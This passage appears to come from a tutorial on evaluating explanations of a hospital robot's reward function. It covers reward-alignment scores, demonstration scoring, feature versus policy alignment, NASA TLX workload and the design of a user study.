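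Tests of understanding have limits too. According to Shymanski and colleagues, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither ratings nor tests of a person's mental model predict very well how much an explanation helps a human and an AI work together, and recommends measuring the team's performance. So if the hospital wants fewer blocked corridors, it should also count blocked corridors.

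### The four measures from 2021

Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests of how well a person understands a reward. Two ask about features and two ask about behaviour.

| Measure | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes in her own words what the robot considers and how important each thing is | Overlap with the robot's reward |
| Feature sub-selection | Picks the relevant features from a list that includes false ones, and gives them weights | Overlap with the robot's reward |
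| Preference elicitation | Picks the best of several trajectories, over several questions | Share of correct choices |
| Best demonstration | Produces the best trajectory she can | 1 − regret / best possible reward |

The overlap score for the first two is

overlap = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

H contains the features the person mentions and every comparison she makes between their weights. R is the corresponding set for the robot. The score is the number of items that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one.

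Suppose a nurse says that the robot keeps away from people and tries not to spill things, but people come first. A researcher would code this as three items: closeness to people, tray tilt, and closeness outweighing tilt. If ties count as comparisons, R has 36 items, made up of the robot's eight features and the 28 comparisons between pairs of them. The nurse scores 3/36, or 0.08, although everything she said is correct. Free response favours people who talk at length, so the hospital should compare scores between groups of readers and not expect anyone to score near 1.

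In feature sub-selection, people don't have to recall features because they tick them on a list, but the list can also hint at the answers. It includes false features to discourage people from ticking everything. With four false features added to the robot's eight, someone who ticked all twelve would score at most 36/78, or 0.46.

In preference elicitation, software chooses the questions whose answers should reveal the most about the weights the person has in mind. If she ranks a set of routes instead of picking one, the designers can score her ranking with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Best demonstration is harder because she has to find a good route herself.

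Sanneman and Shah also proposed adding the free-response and sub-selection scores into a feature score, the other two into a policy score, and all four into a total.

Other tests suit particular readers of an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers describe a counterfactual test, in which people identify what would have to change for the robot to act differently, and a goal test, in which they pick the robot's goal from a list. They point out that a test can't be used with an explanation that contains the answer. A 2021 survey, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, also lists tests of whether people can detect a model's errors, which an operator in charge of a dozen robots needs to do.

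### Ranking features

In their later experiments, Sanneman and colleagues used a simpler feature test called *feature ranking*. The person puts a fixed set of features in order of importance, and the score is

feature ranking = |W_H ∩ W_R| / |W_H ∪ W_R|

W_H and W_R are the sets of pairwise comparisons in her ranking and the robot's. Four features make six pairs. If she orders five pairs correctly, the two sets share five comparisons. The union also includes both her version and the robot's version of the sixth pair, which makes seven comparisons, so she scores 5/7, or 0.71.

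A random ranking of four features scores 0.37 on average, so that score is less impressive than it looks. The designers should report the 0.37 baseline beside the results, because many readers will assume that guessing scores 0.

The score also depends only on the order of the weights' sizes. If the true weights of the robot's four headings are 8, 6, 3 and 2, someone who thinks they are 20, 3, 2 and 1 still scores 1, the full mark. But she will expect the robot to spill far more soup than it really would to avoid a visitor. The comparisons also ignore each weight's sign, so someone who believes the robot is rewarded for approaching people could score 1 too. A separate question about whether each heading raises or lowers the reward would catch this mistake.

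### Scoring a demonstration

The 2021 formula for best demonstration divides regret by the best possible reward. With R* for the reward of the best trajectory and R_H for the reward of the person's, it reduces to a simple ratio:

1 − (R* − R_H) / R* = R_H / R*

This works when the rewards are well above zero. But in the original example, the hospital robot's best route has a reward of −0.5 and the main corridor has a reward of −5.0. A person who chooses the main corridor scores −5.0 / −0.5 = 10, while a person who answers correctly scores 1.

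A best reward close to zero causes a different problem, because the same mistake then changes the score far more. A person whose route earns half a point less than the best route scores 0.95 if the best reward is 10, −4 if it is 0.1, and −49 if it is 0.01. Standardised features make rewards near zero common, since a delivery that is average on every feature has a reward of exactly zero.

Sanneman and colleagues' later version divides by the gap between the best and worst trajectories:

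best demonstration = 1 − (R* − R_H) / (R* − R_worst)

The table applies both versions to the four routes from the fidelity tests, where the robot prefers route B.

| Route chosen | Reward | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | −4.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | −5.0 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| C | −8.0 | 1.78 | 0.59 |
| D | −13.0 | 2.89 | 0.00 |

The first version ranks the routes in reverse. The later version always ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when the same amount is added to every route's total.

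The score depends heavily on the worst trajectory. If the designers added a fifth route with a reward of −100, the score for D would rise from 0 to 0.91. A robot with no time limit could drive in circles forever and might have no worst trajectory, so Sanneman and colleagues assume a task of limited length. The designers need to fix the set of routes before the study. They should also calculate the average score from guessing, which is 0.63 for these four routes.

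### Two kinds of understanding

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, tested whether measures like these all capture the same thing. They ran an experiment with human participants and applied factor analysis to the scores. If all the measures reflected a single kind of understanding, one hidden factor would account for most of the correlations between them.

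The analysis found two kinds of alignment. Sanneman describes *feature alignment* as how similar a person's features and weights are to the robot's, and *policy alignment* as how similar the resulting behaviour is. The term is "alignment" rather than "understanding" because the same scores can also measure how well a robot has learned a person's reward.

A measure's *loading* is how strongly it reflects its factor. Loadings were weaker for the policy measures than for the feature measures. Sanneman and colleagues think this is probably because turning a reward into a good plan is an additional task, which a person can fail even if she knows the weights.

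These results are a reason not to add all four scores into one total. A technician who can recite the weights but can't predict a route would get about the same total as a porter who predicts well but can't explain why, though they need different help. The weaker loadings also suggest asking several prediction questions, since one route may be a poor measure of a person's ability to predict. The factor analysis does not show that either score predicts how well someone works beside a robot.

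### What these tests miss in an abstraction

Feature tests work only when the explanation uses the same features as the test. An abstraction replaces those features with higher-level ones, so a reader who has seen only "risk to people" cannot rank closeness against speed.

To see how much this matters, imagine three readers who remember everything they saw. The first saw all eight features, the second saw only the three with the largest weights, and the third saw the four headings, their weights and the names of the features under each. The second reader assumes the missing features are all equally minor. The third assumes each heading's weight is split equally between its two features. The table gives scores for both kinds of ranking, using the feature ranking formula and counting a tie as a possible answer for each pair.

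| Test | Full list | Three features | Four headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the eight raw features | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Rank the four headings | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Predict the corridor in the quiet hour | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Predict whether the robot prefers to pass people close and slow or far and fast | Right | Right | Cannot tell |

In the raw-feature ranking, the reader of the headings comes last. She agrees with the robot on 21 of the 28 pairs, compared with 22 for the reader of three features. But of the two, only she correctly predicts the corridor in the quiet hour. A study that used only the raw-feature ranking would choose the explanation that leads its reader to predict the wrong corridor.

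A study that used only the headings would have the opposite problem, because the third reader would get full marks without knowing how the robot chooses between distance and speed.

The hospital should therefore use both rankings and add prediction questions about situations where the features in a group diverge. To write such a question, the designers raise one feature by one unit, lower the other by one unit, and keep everything else the same.

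| Heading | The choice | What the robot prefers | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to people | Close and slow, or far and fast | Far and fast | 4 |
| Rough handling | Tilted and smooth, or level and jerky | Level and jerky | 4 |
| Delay | Long with few stops, or short with many | Short with many stops | 2 |
| Wear | More battery use, or more door contacts | Neither | 0 |

"Wear" gives no usable question because its two features have equal weights.

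### Measuring workload

The NASA Task Load Index, or TLX, asks people to rate a task they have just finished on six scales:

- **Mental demand:** how much thinking it took.
- **Physical demand:** how much bodily effort it took.
- **Temporal demand:** how rushed they felt.
- **Performance:** how well they think they did.
- **Effort:** how hard they had to work to do that well.
- **Frustration:** how irritated or stressed they felt.

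The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high answer means more workload on all six scales. Sanneman and colleagues gave each question 21 options.

An overall workload score doesn't show which kinds of demand contributed to it. Merker and colleagues compared people who answered a robot's questions on a screen with an earlier group who had physically guided its arm. The screen group's average workload was 6.8 points lower, but the gap shrank to 2.6 points without the physical demand scale, and neither difference was significant. Reading a table of weights takes almost no physical effort for any table, so including physical demand in the overall score makes any real difference smaller. The hospital should report all six scales and choose in advance the one it cares about most, presumably mental demand.

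Totals from different studies may not be comparable either. The original questionnaire weights the scales by how much each one mattered to the person, but many researchers skip this step. Some average the six answers and others add them. The fitted workload of 156 at zero bits in the colour experiment can't be an average out of 100, so it isn't comparable with Merker and colleagues' scores in the twenties.

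People's ratings also depend on what they are asked to rate. Sanneman and colleagues asked about the effort of understanding the values of the squares, which is much narrower than the whole task. A nurse asked to rate "using the robot" after a hard shift may instead rate how hard the shift was.

The TLX relies on what people remember and are willing to report, so the designers could add an objective measure. One option is a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a call light comes on. If people respond more slowly while reading one explanation than while reading another, that explanation probably takes more of their attention. Sanneman and colleagues also mention heart rate, skin and eye measurements, but these are more invasive and harder to use outside a laboratory. Gyevnar and Towers suggest timing people's answers, which is easy but very noisy.

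### A study for the hospital robot

The hospital wants to know whether staff can predict the robot's behavior about as well from the four headings as from the full list, with less effort, and better than from a list of three features. A study with 36 staff could answer this fairly well. If each person tries all three explanations, that would usually be enough people to detect an average difference between two explanations about half as large as the standard deviation of the individual differences.

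Someone who has just seen the full list will remember it when she sees the headings, so each explanation needs its own reward function. All three should use the same eight features with different weights, and two can be invented for a simulated robot. At least one should defy common sense, for instance by weighting delay above rough handling. Otherwise people will answer correctly without reading the explanations. A separate group of about a dozen staff should answer the same questions with no explanation, to measure how many can be answered by common sense alone.

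Three explanations can be shown in six orders. Merker and colleagues assigned equal numbers of people to each order in their study with the real arm. The hospital also has to rotate which reward goes with which explanation. Three rotations and six orders make 18 combinations, each of which would have two people.

The hospital floor plan on which people choose routes should show each weight beside the thing it applies to, because a separate display may have made the colour experiment harder. A group of visitors would be labelled −5 and −3 in the full version and −8 in the short one. The scenes must be identical for all three explanations. Colouring each corridor by its total reward would be easier to read, but it would reveal the answers.

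For each explanation, a participant would go through these steps.

1. **Practice.** She works through two examples with the answers shown, using a reward that does not appear in the test.
2. **Free response.** She says how the robot decides. This has to come before any question that names a feature.
3. **Predictions.** She chooses between two routes twelve times. Four choices are ordinary, four depend on features missing from the short list, and four involve members of a group that diverge.
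4. **Demonstration.** She draws the best route for one delivery.
5. **Rankings.** She ranks the four headings and then the eight raw features.
6. **Workload and satisfaction.** She fills in the TLX and rates the explanation before learning her score.

The mix of prediction questions matters because each explanation has a weakness. The headings would score poorly if all twelve questions were about diverging members, and the short list would score poorly if all twelve were about missing features. The designers should report results for the three types of question separately, then weight them by how often each situation occurs in real deliveries.

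Lucky guesses were a problem in the colour experiment. Someone who guesses will get six of the twelve predictions right on average, and ten or more about 2% of the time. For the drawn route, the designers can have a program draw thousands of random routes and use the average score of those routes as the baseline.

Sanneman and colleagues used two attention checks, one before and one after the test scenarios, and the hospital can do the same. It should decide in advance what will exclude a participant, and report how many people it excluded from each explanation's group. If the full list exhausts people so much that they fail the checks, excluding them would make the list look better than it is.

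The designers also need to decide beforehand what counts as "about as well". They might accept one extra wrong prediction in twelve. The study would then support the headings only if the confidence interval for the difference ruled out a larger loss. A non-significant result would not be enough, since a small study can easily miss a real difference.

The designers can use the pattern of errors to decide what to change. If people fail mainly on "close and slow or far and fast", the designers can print the 5 and the 3 beside "risk to people" or give each feature its own row. If people rank the headings correctly but predict ordinary routes badly, they know the weights but can't apply them, so a few example deliveries would probably help more than another table. If the headings don't reduce mental demand, the hospital has no reason to replace the full list.
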